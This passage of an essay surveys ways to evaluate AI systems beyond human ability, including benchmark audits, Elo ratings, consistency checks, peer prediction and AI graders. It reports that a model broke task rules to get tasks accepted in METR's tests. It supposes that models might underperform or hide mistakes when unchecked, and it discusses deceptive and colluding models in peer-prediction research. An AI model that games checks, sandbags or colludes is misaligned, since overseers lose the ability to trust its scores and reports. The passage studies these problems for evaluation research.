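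This audit looked only at tasks that a model tended to fail, so it was more likely to find tests that reject good code than tests that accept bad code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit that found both faults in SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI had recommended. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little. This was the fault engineers chose most often on 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

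The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. If that estimate is right, only 70% of the tasks are sound, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken ones. Some of those passes may be good solutions and others may be incomplete fixes that got past a lax test, but the pass rate doesn't distinguish between them.

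So it took a great deal of human judgement to find out how far a score produced without a judge could be trusted. Engineers only had to judge the tests, which they could do however advanced the models' code became, so this is a weaker objection to the method than it may seem. They can also review the tests once and use the result for every model. But such reviews can miss faults, as they did in SWE-bench Verified, where three experts had already reviewed each task.

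### Competition

In a game with clear rules, the result supplies the verdict. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, turns results into ratings. If player A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and player B has rating *R*<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score against B is

*E*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal ratings give 0.5. If A is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. After each game, A's rating changes by *K* × (*S* − *E*<sub>A</sub>), where *S* is the actual score and *K* sets how fast ratings move. With *K* at 20, a favourite by 400 points gains about two points for a win and loses about 18 for a defeat.

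No human grades the moves, and the weakest player doesn't have to play the strongest. Suppose one engine scores 0.91 against the human world champion and a second engine scores 0.91 against the first. The second engine is then 800 points above the champion, and the formula predicts that it would score 0.99 against him. Evaluators can keep adding stronger engines in this way long after games against humans have stopped being informative. This fully solves the evaluation problem in chess, where grandmasters could no longer recognise a good move.

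Elo ratings are relative, however. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes no prediction, so ratings don't measure how close the best engine is to perfect play. They also reduce each player to one number. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, and all three play each other equally often, they end up with about the same rating, and the formula predicts an even match between any two. A system may also have a high rating despite a weakness that none of its opponents has found.

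The larger limitation is that most work has no rules that determine a winner. Some chatbot leaderboards instead ask people which of two answers they prefer and fit similar ratings to the votes, but those ratings again depend on human judges. If voters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the more fluent system gets too high a rating, and more votes make that rating more precise without correcting it.

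### Waiting for the outcome

People can also score forecasts without knowing how the forecaster arrived at them. A common measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so a system that averages well below that on a set of hard questions has some forecasting skill. People still have to judge whether the event occurred as the question defined it, but this is usually easy if they wrote the question carefully. The doctors in the Boston emergency-room study had a similar advantage over the model they were grading, because they could read the patients' later records.

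A forecast about 2031 can't be scored until 2031, when the system that made it will be long out of use. Evaluators can ask about next week instead, but then they have to assume that skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones, and they can't check that assumption until the long-range outcomes are known.

Forecasts of rare events take even longer to check. Suppose a system estimates the risk of an accident at one in a thousand, while engineers estimate it at one in a hundred. Ruling out the engineers' figure with 95% confidence would take about 300 similar cases without an accident.

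Predictions are harder to score when people act on them. Suppose a system inspects data on 100 dams and warns that ten will fail within a year. Engineers reinforce those ten, and none fails. The outcome would be the same whether the reinforcement prevented ten failures or was unnecessary. Manheim's superhuman adviser is the reverse case, where the advice goes untested because doctors refuse to prescribe the drug it recommends.

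A randomised trial can sometimes separate the two possibilities. If the evaluators follow the system's advice in a randomly chosen half of the cases and the usual practice in the other half, the difference in outcomes measures what the advice is worth, even if nobody understands it. But the trial needs many similar cases, so it can't be run on a decision that a government will make only once. It also needs an outcome that people agree on, and it means leaving some dams unreinforced.

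### Is checking easier than producing?

These methods all draw some support from the general argument that people can often check work they could never have produced. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 89 × 97 works. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved it, that finding the answer to some of these problems takes vastly longer than checking the evidence.

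The best defence of the argument also relies on evaluators being able to choose what form of work they accept. They can require a proof in Lean, or a program together with a proof that it meets its specification, and give no credit for anything else. The system then has to make its own work checkable. A more capable system should be better at this, so checking might become easier as systems improve. The Navier–Stokes problem had been open for nearly 90 years, and formalising and verifying the solution took less than a day of computing.

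Even in chess, though, checking a move can be as hard as finding it, because confirming that it is the best one available requires working out where the alternatives lead. Elo ratings avoid this problem because they measure a player's results over many games without verifying any single move. They can therefore show which engine is stronger, but they don't help someone judge an engine's advice on one important decision.

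Hidden flaws are a more common difficulty. A single bad input shows that a program has a fault, but to show that it has none, a tester has to rule out failure on every input. If a fault appears on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Demanding a formal proof is attractive because a proof covers every input, but it only covers the properties that somebody thought to put in the specification.

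In open-ended research, it may not be clear what to check the work against. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of the questions in the 722 manuscripts itself, because those questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. A system that chooses its own questions can solve more of them by choosing easier ones. Even if Lean verified every proof, the evaluator would still have to decide which theorems were worth proving.

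Strategic advice may be the hardest kind of task to score without a judge. Whether advice about a merger or an arms negotiation is good depends on how other people respond, the results may take years to appear, and nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. A system can't attach a short piece of evidence showing that its advice is right. A reader can look for bad reasoning or factual errors, but advice with neither can still be wrong.

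The argument that checking work is easier than doing it therefore holds for tasks where success can be defined in advance and a system can supply evidence that a program can check. These tasks are important, and for them the claim that evaluation depends on scalable oversight is false or nearly so. The argument does not support the same conclusion for other tasks.

### Deciding which successes count

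Even where tests decide whether a task is complete, people may have to decide whether the success is legitimate. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates leading AI models, ran into this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half of the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of the task. METR detected this more often than in any other public model that it had tested with the same set-up, and the estimate changed enormously with the treatment of those runs:

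| Treatment of the rule-breaking runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

Counting the runs as successes measures how often the model gets a task accepted by whatever means. Counting them as failures measures how often it completes a task within the rules, but may underestimate its skill, because it might have been able to do some of those tasks properly. Excluding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take a human 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

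All three figures also depend on METR having found every rule-breaking run. Any run it missed counts as a success under every treatment, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. Finding these runs requires judging what the model did and whether the task allowed it, which an automatic test of the final result does not do.

METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was sensible, but it required an expert to judge mixed evidence, which an automatic score is supposed to make unnecessary.

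METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, summarises an assessment of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. When progress is easy to verify, the agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as rewriting an existing program, finding security vulnerabilities or making code more efficient. They did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of how an adversary would behave.

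One likely reason is that a program supplies the reward on automatically scored tasks, so developers can train a model on them as often as they like. If so, AI systems are furthest ahead on the tasks that are easiest to score without a judge, and a superhuman score in programming or mathematics does not show that the same system gives superhuman advice. Evaluators have to test the advice separately, without an automatic checker like Lean.

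## Estimating accuracy when nobody knows the answers

Even without an automatic checker or an outcome to wait for, evaluators may know that two answers can't both be right, that one option is wrong, or how the system performs on similar tasks they can check. Researchers have tried to base measurements on each kind of partial knowledge. If one of these measurements gave a system's accuracy on superhuman tasks, evaluating those tasks would not depend on scalable oversight.

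### Consistency checks

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a law will pass and a 50% chance that it won't. The two probabilities add up to 120%, so we can tell before the vote that at least one is wrong. If the law passes, the two forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.17, and if it fails, 0.37. Forecasts of 60% and 40% would have averaged 0.16 or 0.36, which is better by 0.01 either way.

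*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general test. The evaluator finds a rule that the right answers to a set of related questions must obey, whatever those answers are, and then looks for cases where the model's answers break it. Each case proves that at least one of the answers is wrong but doesn't show which one.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays chess at a superhuman level. Unlike Elo ratings, consistency checks can expose errors in the engine's evaluation of a single position. Leela scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The score should stay the same if, for example, someone rotates a board that has no pawns or a player makes the only legal move.

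| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare. In one case, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that was a blunder. After Black played it, Leela's estimate fell to 0%. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before giving a rating reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that actively looked for failures found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling.

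Language models did much worse at forecasting. Fluri and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for the probability of an event and of its negation, which should add up to 100%. The total was off by more than 20 percentage points in 52.6% of cases for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% for GPT-4. A harder check used Bayes' rule, which requires the chance of A times the chance of B given A to equal the chance of B times the chance of A given B. GPT-3.5-turbo's answers broke this rule badly in 68.6% of cases and GPT-4's in 58.8%, a much smaller improvement than on the first check.

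In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decided again after the researchers altered the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to a suspect with the original record but granted it when the record was worse. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording the fact it gave the most weight reversed half of its findings of no violation.

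Passing these checks, however, does not prove that a system is accurate. An engine that rated every position 0 would pass all four chess checks. A forecaster who always answered 50% would pass the negation check, and a bail system that jailed everyone would never favour the worse record. Even when a system fails a check, we learn little about how large its errors are. In the law example, the inconsistency accounts for only 0.01 of the Brier score, and the rest depends on the vote.

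Consistency may still be a useful clue to accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested forecasters built on eight language models, using questions whose outcomes were already known. Inconsistency across all the checks combined had a correlation of between 0.49 and 0.85 with the Brier score, depending on the set of questions and the measure of inconsistency. The models' error rates on college-level MMLU questions had correlations of 0.38 and 0.55 with the Brier score. Individual checks varied a lot. On questions from forecasting platforms, the correlation was 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities and 0.60 for the negation check. On questions generated from news articles, the correlation for the negation check was −0.36, so the forecasters that were more consistent about negation were, if anything, less accurate.

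The correlation may also disappear once developers optimise for consistency. Paleka and colleagues wrote a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to make them agree with one another. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program targeted, but not reliably more accurate.

Consistency checks can replace oversight for showing that a system is unreliable, because the evaluator only has to know the rule that the answers should follow, not the answers themselves. But consistency checks are at best a rough proxy for how often the system is right, and somebody has to validate that proxy on questions with known answers.

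### Experts who can only rule options out

A cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what is wrong with the patient. Yin and colleagues show how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgements, which they call complementary labels.

Take a multiple-choice test with *K* options per question, one of them right. For each question, an expert has ruled out one wrong option, and each of the *K* − 1 wrong options was equally likely to be the one. Let *A* be the model's accuracy and *m* the share of questions on which the model chose the ruled-out option. A right answer never matches the ruled-out option, while a wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(*K* − 1). Therefore

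*m* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1)

and rearranging gives

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *m*

On questions with four options, a model that chooses the ruled-out option 10% of the time is right 70% of the time. The evaluator learns this without knowing which of the model's other answers are right.

The estimate will be too high if experts tend to rule out the most obviously wrong option, because models will tend to avoid it too. If the same model, when wrong, chose the ruled-out option one time in ten rather than one time in three, *m* would be 3% and the estimate would be 91%. To prevent this, the protocol has the specialist responsible for a randomly chosen option judge whether it is right. This gives a complementary label if the option is judged wrong and an ordinary label if it is judged right.

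But random selection doesn't protect against specialists' mistakes. If they reject the right option 10% of the time, a model that is 90% accurate on four-option questions gets an estimated accuracy of about 82%. In Manheim's cancer example, an oncologist who can't see the tumour will rule out cancer, and the model that found the tumour will lose marks.

A complementary label also carries less information than an ordinary one. With *K* options and accuracy *A*, it takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* complementary labels to match the precision of one ordinary label. That is about 3.9 with four options and 70% accuracy, where estimating the accuracy to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 1,240 complementary labels or 320 ordinary ones. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it takes 71 complementary labels to match one ordinary label.

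The finance experiment came close to this last case. A model read Japanese companies' financial reports and assigned each company to one of 16 industries. On a benchmark of 496 reports, its estimated accuracy was 19.4% from ordinary labels and 10.8% from complementary ones, but the complementary estimate was nearly useless because its standard deviation was 16 points. On an extended set of 3,269 reports, the estimates were 21.7% and 26.6%, and that standard deviation fell to about six points. The method did better in the medical experiment, where the model sorted abstracts of research papers by type of disease. Estimated accuracy there was 70.4% from ordinary labels and 68.8% from complementary ones, with a standard deviation of about one point.

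No specialists took part in either experiment. Yin and colleagues generated the labels from known answers because they considered real superhuman tasks too expensive to collect. The results therefore support the arithmetic but don't show how often a real cardiologist or industry analyst would be wrong.

If the specialist responsible for each option can reliably say whether it is right, the evaluator can check the model's answer by asking the one specialist responsible for that option, and doesn't need the estimator. Complementary labels do have one advantage, which is that an evaluator can collect them once and reuse them for every later model. They would also be useful if specialists could rule options out but never confirm one. In that case, though, specialists would probably rule out some wrong options more readily than others, which would bias the estimate.

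Under the protocol's assumptions, asking every specialist about a question would reveal the answer. The method is therefore for questions that no single expert can answer but all of them together can. It also needs a fixed list of options, although Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work can be put in this form. When a product fails, for instance, each component's engineers can say whether the fault lies elsewhere. Partitioned supervision still relies on human judgement of the answers, divided among more people, so it is a form of oversight rather than a replacement for it.

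### Scoring models by how well they predict each other

Peer prediction is a way of getting honest answers from a crowd when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and another model, the "expert", estimates how likely one of them (the target) was to give the answer it gave. The expert may be far weaker than the models it is helping to evaluate. It then reads the answer of a different model (the source) and makes the estimate again. The source earns

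log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

If the expert's estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the source earns log 2, or about 0.69. If the estimate doesn't change, the source earns nothing, and if it falls, the source loses points. The models take turns in the two roles.

The idea is that informed answers help to predict less informed ones more than the reverse. Someone who can solve a tricky problem, for example, can often guess the mistakes of people who can't. If all the models share the same beliefs about how their answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium: no model can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version of this result for models whose beliefs differ, provided there are enough models and the experts' beliefs come from the same distribution as the other models'.

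The researchers tested peer prediction on about 37,000 questions with known answers, which they withheld from the method. Some models were told to deceive, and the researchers checked whether the scores distinguished them from honest models. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the models were more than 100 times the size of the expert. This is unusual, because a grader normally becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between it and the system it grades grows.

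However, the theory only covers models that lie alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. If every model reversed its answers to yes-or-no questions, the answers would predict one another just as well as before, once the expert had learned to expect the reversal. Models could also go wrong together without colluding. If most of them have learned the same misconception from similar training data, the answers of the one model that is correct may predict the others' answers poorly, so it may score badly. Tests on questions with known answers can reveal such errors, but nobody would notice them on a superhuman task.

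The scores are also relative, so we can use them to rank the models that took part but not to tell how often any of them is right. Peer prediction is best seen as a form of scalable oversight with an unusually weak supervisor. Its advantage over an ordinary AI judge is that the supervisor doesn't have to decide who is right.

### Benchmarks of unsolved questions

*UQ* (Nie, Liu et al., 2025) tests models on 500 unsolved questions from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, on subjects from mathematics to history and science fiction. The questions have no reference answers that could contain errors or leak into training data, and a correct answer is useful in itself. AI validators screen the models' answers, and people then try to verify the ones that pass.

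The best model passed the validators' screening on 15% of the questions. This figure is compatible with very different levels of accuracy under the formula for an imperfect grader. If the validators accept 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, the model answered about 11% of the questions correctly. If they accept half of the correct answers and no wrong ones, it answered 30% correctly. If they accept 15% of wrong answers, it may have answered none correctly.

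Human verification narrows this down, and Nie and colleagues report that it had already confirmed some of the answers. Each confirmed answer counts towards a lower bound on the number solved, as the Lean proofs did for OpenAI's open problems. But people can only confirm answers they are able to check. A benchmark of unsolved questions therefore needs oversight at least as much as an ordinary benchmark does, because it has no answer key and relies entirely on validators and human reviewers.

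### Extrapolating from tasks that people can check

Evaluators could also measure accuracy on tasks they can check and extend the trend to tasks they can't. Suppose they have sorted tasks into levels of difficulty and can check the first three, on which a model gets 94%, 89% and 80% right. The odds of a correct answer are then about 16 to 1, 8 to 1 and 4 to 1, halving at each level. If the pattern continues, the model will get 67% right at the fourth level and 50% at the fifth.

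This requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the answers. Researchers often infer difficulty from how many people or models fail a task, but they can't count failures on tasks that nobody can check. METR measures difficulty by how long a skilled human needs to complete a task, which doesn't work for tasks no human can do.

The harder tasks must also require more of the same skill, not a different one. A model might solve every task in the first three levels with methods it has seen before, while the fourth level requires a method that nobody has written down. Its accuracy could then collapse with no warning in the earlier results.

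Finally, the model must perform equally well whether or not people can check the task. This assumption is hard to defend. Models already seem to do best on tasks that a program can score. A model that recognises when nobody can check its work might also try less hard or hide its mistakes. The data can't rule this out, because they all come from tasks that people can check.

Evaluators can partly test these assumptions. They could use results from the first two levels to predict those at the third, then check the prediction, or they could set tasks that look impossible to check but whose answers they secretly have. Success would be decent evidence about the fourth level, but much weaker evidence about the tenth.

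Forecasting allows a more direct test because the answers eventually become known. Paleka and colleagues found their correlation between consistency and accuracy on questions that resolved by August 2024, and they hypothesise that it extends to longer horizons and better forecasters. They have also published 3,000 consistency checks based on 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Once those questions resolve, anyone can see whether the forecasters that did best on the checks were also the most accurate.

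Most superhuman tasks have no such date. Like consistency checks, extrapolation doesn't require anyone to judge individual outputs, but it also gives an estimate of accuracy. It would therefore replace oversight if its assumptions held. But the best evidence for those assumptions would come from checking a sample of the superhuman outputs, which itself requires oversight.

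## AI graders and the limits of what they can certify

An AI grader, also called an AI judge or LLM-as-a-judge, is a language model that scores the outputs of an AI system. AI graders were already common in 2023, when they carried out 58% of the evaluations on LangChain, a platform for building AI applications, according to figures Huyen quotes. An AI grader is the obvious candidate for checking a sample of superhuman outputs because it works quickly and may know more than the people available, but evaluators also need some way to tell whether the grader is right.

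### From prompt to score

A typical prompt for an AI grader, from *TrustJudge* (2025), contains a question and two assistants' answers, and asks the grader to compare them on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. It tells the grader to ignore the order and length of the answers, write a short explanation, and finish with a letter that indicates the better answer or a tie, in a format that a program can read.

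An early paper on the method, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), describes this pairwise comparison and an alternative in which the grader scores each answer separately. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred. Separate scoring avoids this growth, but it may miss small differences, and the scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when evaluators change the grading model.

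The prompt must also define the grading criteria. Huyen compares three open-source tools that measure "faithfulness", meaning how closely an answer sticks to the text supplied with the question. One scores it from 1 to 5, another as 0 or 1, and the third as yes or no, each with different instructions, so their scores aren't comparable. The evaluator can make the criteria more precise with a *rubric*, which lists what a good answer must contain, or supply a reference answer.

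An AI grader may give a different verdict when it runs the same prompt again. In a 2023 experiment that Huyen describes, adding worked examples to GPT-4's prompt raised its consistency from 65% to 77.5% but quadrupled the cost. Many graders also favour whichever answer comes first, so careful evaluators ask twice, with the order reversed, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that when graders score single answers without a reference answer, the scores are unstable and bunch near the top of the scale, with frequent ties.

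Next, a program combines the verdicts into a score. Suppose system A wins in both orders on 40% of questions, system B wins in both orders on 30%, and the verdict flips with the order on the other 30%. A's win rate is 55% if the flips count as ties and 57% if the evaluator drops them.

The last step is validation, in which people label a sample of the outputs and the evaluator reports how often the grader agrees with them. Many evaluators skip this step. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most pipelines treat AI verdicts as ground truth or apply rough fixes, such as combining those from several prompts. Other evaluators have too few human labels. For *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code samples, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. Most of the resulting agreement figures therefore compare one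 model with another, which the paper acknowledges as a weakness.

### What agreement with humans can show

In the best-known comparison, from 2023, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

GPT-4 is long out of date, but figures for newer graders are not clearly higher. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three experts sort 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality. The researchers then checked whether the average score from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the same pairs as equal. The average matched the experts on 79.8% of pairs, but the researchers had deliberately picked hard cases, so the result doesn't show that graders have got worse.

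Specialist subjects seem harder for AI to grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that AI grading of a Polish legal qualification exam differed substantially from an expert committee's marks. *The LLM-Judge Ceiling* (2026), a personal blog post on tianpan.co, gives second-hand figures of 64–68% agreement in fields such as dietetics, mental health and legal reasoning.

All of these figures depend on the human labels being right. Suppose each output is either correct or wrong, the human label is right with probability *h*, the grader's verdict is right with probability *g*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

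agreement = *h* × *g* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *g*)

If a grader's accuracy rises by ten points, its agreement with human judges rises by 10 × (2*h* − 1) points, where *h* is the fraction of cases the humans judge correctly. That is nine points when the humans are right 95% of the time, but only two when they are right 60% of the time. If they are right half the time, every grader agrees with them half the time, however accurate it is. If they are right less than half the time, perhaps because the system's wrong answers are persuasive, more accurate graders agree with them less.

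The grader's errors may not be independent of the humans' either. A grader that shares the humans' misconceptions agrees with them more often than the formula predicts, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that graders trained on human evaluations inherit the biases in them. If every MT-Bench question had one right verdict and the human raters' errors were independent of each other, each rater would have to be right about 89% of the time for two of them to agree 81% of the time. GPT-4, which agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, could then be right anywhere from 74% to 96% of the time, depending on how many of the disagreements were its own mistakes.

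*Judging the Judges* (2024) tested 11 graders on a simple task where people reliably agree, on the reasoning that if a grader fails there, its grades on other tasks should be treated with caution. Passing is weaker evidence of how a grader will do elsewhere, as the results for the mathematics graders showed. One reason is that a grader may do well only on questions it can answer itself.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested AI graders on business and finance questions, such as comparing three ways of reporting an ownership interest in another company. People and AI graders marked whether the same model answers were correct. Without a reference answer, the graders agreed closely with the people only on questions that the graders could answer correctly themselves.

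A grader's overall accuracy can hide how poorly it grades answers to questions it can't answer itself. Suppose a grader can answer 80% of the questions on a test, and it correctly grades 95% of the answers to those questions but only 60% of the answers to the rest. Its overall accuracy is 88%. If the same rates hold on a harder test, where it can answer only 20% of the questions, its overall accuracy falls to 67%.

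### Correcting many AI verdicts with a few true labels

An evaluator with some true labels can use them to correct an AI grader's score as well as to check the grader's accuracy. Suppose an AI grader marks 10,000 outputs and accepts 80% of them. Experts then establish the correct verdicts for a random sample of 100 other outputs from the same system. The experts find that 74 are right, but the grader accepts 82, of which 72 are right and 10 are wrong. The grader's acceptance rate is eight points too high on this sample, so the evaluator subtracts eight points from 80% and estimates the system's accuracy at 72%.

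Prediction-powered inference gives the right answer on average, however biased the AI grader is. It is also more precise than using the experts' labels alone, because the AI and expert verdicts usually agree, so the difference between them varies less than the verdicts themselves. In this example, the standard error falls from 4.4 points to 3.4. A refined version of the method gives the AI verdicts less weight when they are poor predictors of the true ones.

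Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much labour this can save. If the AI verdicts and the true verdicts have a correlation of *r*, then *n* true labels can do the work of at most

*n* / (1 − *r*²)

labels. With a correlation of 0.6, 100 labels do the work of about 156, and with 0.9, about 526. The method approaches this limit as the number of AI verdicts grows, and no number of them can exceed it.

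Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can beat this limit when both kinds of verdict are yes-or-no, the labelled outputs are a random sample, and the method does not model how the verdicts depend on the particular question.

The limit can vary widely between graders. For a system that is right 90% of the time, the good grader from the earlier example, which accepts 95% of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones, makes 100 labels as informative as about 253 would be without it. The weak grader, which accepts 70% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones, adds less information than one more label would.

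### Why a grader that trails the system saves at most half the labels

If the system improves until it is right 97% of the time, 100 labels combined with the same good grader are only as useful as about 150 labels without it. The grader is as accurate as before, but it now makes more mistakes in grading than the system makes in answering.

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem covers this situation. Let *A* be the share of outputs on which the AI verdict matches the true one, and *p* the system's true score. If

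0.5 ≤ *A* ≤ *p*

then *r*² is at most 0.5, so the labels do the work of at most twice their number. In other words, the evaluator still needs at least half as many true labels as without the grader.

A grader that accepts everything gives the correct verdict whenever the system is right, so *A* equals *p*, yet its verdicts contain no information. A grader that meets the theorem's condition is right no more often than this one, and can be more useful only because it makes its mistakes on different outputs. Suppose 90 of 100 outputs are right and the grader makes ten mistakes. It helps most if it rejects all ten wrong outputs and ten right ones. Even then, half of its rejections are false alarms, and 100 labels with the grader are as useful as 180 without it. As the system gets closer to perfect, this best case approaches 200.

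The condition compares the grader's accuracy at grading with the system's accuracy at the task. On yes-or-no questions, grading and answering take the same skill, but on a question with many options, a model can correctly reject an answer without knowing the right one. The bound therefore may not apply to a grader that is worse than the system at the task, if grading is easier. More generally, if the grader makes *ε* times as many mistakes as the system, the labels can be as useful as up to 2/*ε* times as many labels, so a grader that makes half as many mistakes could make them as useful as four times as many.

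In tests, the gains were usually smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, adding a grader made 100 labels as useful as more than 200 only when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the grader, the gain stayed below a factor of two for all six models. Letting the grader give a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped a little, but the gain remained below two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models evaluators use.

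Without any true labels, a high agreement rate doesn't even guarantee the right ranking. An agreement rate of 85% allows a system's score to be off by 15 points in either direction, so only systems more than 30 points apart are sure to be ranked correctly. Dorner and colleagues also show how a ranking can reverse completely. For example, a grader might answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and mark every system against its own answers. Suppose system A is right on those 80 and five others, and system B is right on those 80 and 15 others. A gets 95 marks because it shares 15 of the grader's mistakes, while B gets only 85 despite being more accurate. When Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on MMLU, graded the top ten models of July 2024 in this way, their ranking was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed.

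The theorem also applies to human graders whose verdicts are less accurate than the system's work. Their marks, like an AI grader's, need correcting with true labels and can at most double the value of those labels. Nobody can supply true labels for a superhuman task without help, and without any true labels there is no value to double. AI graders can increase the value of a small set of trustworthy verdicts, but they can't replace the method that produces those verdicts.

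### Graders that share the system's mistakes

An AI grader could be accurate on superhuman tasks even if nobody could prove it. But the evidence so far suggests that different models make similar mistakes, which makes it less likely that one will catch what another misses.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models. On the HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

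Models from the same company or with the same architecture made the same errors more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. The second result is more worrying because using a grader from another company won't necessarily avoid shared errors.

Random picking is a low baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to both people and models. Faulty answer keys could also explain part of the pattern. If the key is wrong, accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked as making the same mistake.

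Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, treating each grader's own answers as the key. A model's answer was marked correct if it matched the grader's, even when both were wrong, and marked wrong if it differed, even when it was right. Every grader overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones. A real grader reads the other model's reasoning and might recognise a better answer than its own, so this set-up probably exaggerates the problem.

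Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested a setup closer to real grading. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, once with multiple-choice options and once without. Nine AI graders then judged whether each free-text answer was correct, without seeing a reference answer. They used the multiple-choice results to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its answers were to the grader's.

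Their measure of similarity allows for the fact that any two accurate models will often agree:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 80% instead, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

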